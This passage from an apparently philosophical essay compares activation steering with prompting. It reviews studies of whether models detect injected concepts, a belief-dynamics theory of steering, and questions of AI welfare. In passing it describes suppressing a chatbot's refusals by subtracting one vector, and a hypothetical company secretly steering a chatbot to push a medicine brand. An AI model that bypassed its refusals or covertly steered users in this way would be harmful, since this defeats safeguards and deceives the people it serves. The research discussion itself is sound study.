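Mishra and colleagues compare steering to a brain–computer interface that moves a muscle by outside stimulation instead of natural motor control. The comparison fits adding a large vector to every token, but not all steering. An engineer who removes a prompt and adds back the exact vector it had contributed, computed separately for each token, puts the model into the state the prompt would have produced, even though she has intervened in its internals. Whether a state can be reached by prompting is therefore a fact about the result of an intervention, and steering can produce both states that prompting can reach and states that it can't.

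### Reports of injected concepts

If a model could reliably report when someone had steered it, and never mistook an odd prompt for steering, its own answers would at least show a difference between prompting and steering. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments on this with Claude models made by Anthropic, Lindsey's employer. The experiments were first published in 2025.

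Lindsey got a vector for a concept such as bread by recording a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He then gave the model a prompt explaining that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials he added the vector to the activations from just before the question until the end of the answer. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before using the concept's word, and named the right concept.

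Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one. Weak injections often went unreported, while very strong ones dominated the answer, as when the model described a faint speck of dust after "dust" was injected. The vectors didn't increase the model's "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it agree with everything.

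In another experiment, Lindsey injected the vector for an unrelated word while a model read a sentence. The model could often name the word when asked what it was thinking about, and could still copy the sentence correctly when asked to repeat it. So injecting the vector for "bread" doesn't have quite the same effect as inserting the word into the text.

Injection can also mislead a model about its own output. When Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a reply where it made no sense, Opus 4.1 called it an accident. When he also injected the vector for bread into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The steering worked in that experiment because the model treated the injected vector as part of its own processing.

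Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two very large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither reported one in the trials without an injection, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple".

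The guesses suggest that the models detect something unusual without identifying what it is. Other control questions make even this uncertain. At many layers, injection made Qwen just as likely to say that *another* model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude there is a real effect at the better settings.

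*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports them with evidence from inside the open model Gemma 3. Some early features respond to many different injected vectors and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the injected concept depends on largely separate mechanisms. The ability to detect injections seems to come from a particular stage of training. Before chatbot training, Gemma reports an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo, reported injections accurately only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

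But these experiments compare an injection with no intervention, so they don't test whether a model can tell steering from prompting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding trials in which the prompt was odd but the activations were unaltered. For example, the prompt might say that the model was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

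Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when the choice was between an injection and nothing, but they also often reported an injection when only the prompt was odd. Given a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did little better than chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 did fairly well on the two-way test but also failed the three-way one. The researchers couldn't test the version of Claude that Lindsey used, because nobody outside Anthropic has the necessary access.

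Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to anything irregular could explain such reports. They don't conclude that models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach a model to distinguish the two interventions. *Steering Awareness* (2025) provides some evidence for this, reporting that researchers can reliably train much smaller models to detect steering. In a related experiment, *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers asked models about concepts injected into earlier messages. According to *Steering Awareness*, they found signs of detection inside the models that the final layers suppress.

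Better detection of steering would be useful to anyone worried about tampering, but it wouldn't make steering different in kind from prompting. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some size. Adding this rule to a model would change its reports but not how steering works. A model's failure to detect steering also doesn't show that steering and prompting are the same in kind. A man may be unable to tell whether a pill or the weather has made him cheerful, and the two causes may still be of different kinds.

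### Disbelieving a prompt

A chatbot told in its prompt that Paris is the capital of Italy can reply that it isn't, and it can decline a request. A steering vector contains no claim or request, so the model has nothing to dispute or decline. Researchers can suppress a chatbot's refusals by subtracting a single vector from its activations, which changes the process that would otherwise have produced the refusal. This difference looks like the reasons test applied to models, provided that "disbelieve" means only that the model answers as if the claim were false.

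Like the test for people, this test doesn't exactly match the distinction between prompting a model and altering its internals. Telling a model in its prompt that it is obsessed with a concept gives it no evidence of anything, and changing the order of the examples in a prompt can change the answer even though the examples support the same conclusion. Some steering also still lets a model use its prompt. A vector that made a model check its sums more carefully might make its answers more sensitive to the numbers in the question.

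Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, present a theory that seems to count against any such line. They treat a model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as the idea that it should answer in the style of a certain personality. Examples in the prompt add evidence, and steering changes the prior, the degree of belief before any evidence comes in. Both then act on the same quantity:

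log odds = b + am + γN^(1−α)

The odds are the probability that the concept applies divided by the probability that it doesn't. N is the number of examples in the prompt and m is the strength of the steering. The other four letters are constants that the researchers fit to a model's answers. The starting belief is b, the weight of steering is a, the weight of the examples is γ, and α makes each example count for less than the one before.

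Suppose b is −6, a is 2, γ is 1 and α is one half, so that N examples add √N to the log odds. With 16 examples and no steering, the log odds are −6 + 4 = −2, a probability of 12%. Steering at strength 1 adds 2 to the log odds, bringing them to 0 and the probability to 50%.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability without steering | Probability with steering of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 12% |
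| 16 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% |

In this invented case, steering that brings the probability to 50% has the same effect as 20 examples. The table also shows that behaviour can change sharply over a fairly narrow range in the number of examples, which the theory predicts for real models.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They used yes-or-no questions about five personalities or outlooks, including narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. That is impressive for a formula with four constants, though the researchers fitted these to average behaviour, not to single answers. The theory considers only one concept and its opposite at a time. Very strong steering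 breaks the pattern, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini.

The two influences still differ within the formula. In the theory, steering shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, while an example counts for or against the concept according to what it shows. If the 16 examples had displayed the opposite personality, they would have lowered the probability, but the steering vector's effect on the log odds would have been unchanged. The main experiments didn't test this difference, because all their examples favoured the target personality. The difference is built into the theory, and it is close to the distinction between influences that are sensitive to reasons and those that are not.

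Calling steering a change in the "prior" is partly a choice of words. Someone could also describe the constant amount it adds as fixed evidence, and the predictions would be the same. But that amount stays the same whatever the facts are, so it isn't much like evidence.

Mishra and colleagues call the belief theory a useful abstraction, but argue that steering and examples are not equivalent mechanisms because they lead to different activations. This is compatible with the findings of Bigelow's group. Their formula predicts the probability of an answer, and many different sets of activations can give the same probability, just as many different circuits can display 56. Neither group's results show whether a description in terms of beliefs or one in terms of activations should decide if two influences are alike in kind.

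### What a conversation leaves behind

When someone learns from a conversation, her synapses change, and she can still remember what she learned a week later. A prompt doesn't change a deployed model's weights, so the next conversation starts as if the first had never happened. Bigelow and colleagues note that researchers mark this difference by contrasting in-context learning with "in-weights" learning.

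In one important respect, prompting a model is therefore less like teaching than like talking to a patient who can follow a discussion but forms no new memories. Some chatbots appear to remember their users, commonly because a program saves notes from earlier conversations and adds them to later prompts, much as the patient could use a notebook. A company may also train its next model on old conversations, but then it is the training that changes the weights.

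This gives models a clear division between stored connections and passing activity that brains lack. The synapses that process a sentence in a brain also store much of the memory of it, so nobody can sort influences on people by which of the two they alter. Both talking and drugs can alter either one. In a model, an engineer can check whether the weights have changed by comparing two files.

But drawing the line at changes to the weights groups prompting with steering, since ordinary steering also leaves the weights alone and its effect stops when the engineer stops adding the vector. Fine-tuning and model editing do change the weights. Anyone who thinks that prompting is innocent and steering is tampering therefore can't appeal to this distinction. Someone who worries mainly about lasting changes can appeal to it, but she should then worry as much about fine-tuning a model on good arguments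 as on bad ones.

The line is also less fundamental than it seems from the two files. An engineer can often store a steering vector permanently in the biases that a model adds at each layer, and the model will then behave exactly as it did when she added the vector while it ran. The only differences are how long the effect lasts and where the numbers are stored.

### Brainwashing and interests

Much of the interest in direct intervention on people comes from the thought that it may wrong them. A language model can be wronged only if it has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. If it has none, steering it wrongs it no more than changing a formula wrongs a spreadsheet. Whether any present model has interests is very uncertain, and the results about activations provide little evidence either way.

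In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad ask whether, if AI systems merited moral consideration, people could align them (make their goals and conduct fit what people want) without mistreating them. They list ten kinds of wrong that a developer would have to avoid, including deception, surveillance and brainwashing. Their main scenario concerns Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, whose makers confine her, monitor her and modify her goals.

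The word "brainwashing" already compares altering a system with altering a person, and it implies that some ways of changing Emma's goals would be acceptable, presumably including giving her good arguments. If the physical-mediation argument worked, it would threaten this contrast between acceptable and unacceptable influence, but Bradley and Saad's list doesn't depend on exactly where the contrast lies. Emma is also a useful case because the difference about weights disappears. A faithful brain emulation would have to form memories, so a conversation would alter her simulated synapses as it alters a person's real ones.

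The comparison with brainwashing is looser for language models. Brainwashing replaces convictions that someone already has, whereas a model's first training produces whatever it has in place of convictions. Later fine-tuning is more like brainwashing, especially if it reverses a value the model had consistently expressed.

*AI Welfare Risks* (Moret, 2025) argues that AI systems may have welfare in the near future, and that reinforcement learning and restrictions on their behaviour could then harm them. Reinforcement learning is training in which a program rewards some outputs and adjusts the weights to make them more frequent. Moret is concerned with how such training might affect a system's welfare, so he doesn't need to show that it is more direct than a prompt. The same concern would apply to a text prompt if it could make a model suffer.

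People can be wronged through a model whether or not the model has interests. Suppose a company secretly makes its chatbot recommend one brand of medicine to worried customers. It could do this with a hidden instruction in the prompt, a steering vector or a few hours of fine-tuning. Whichever method it used, the customers would have the same complaint, and the recommendation would reach them as text they read.
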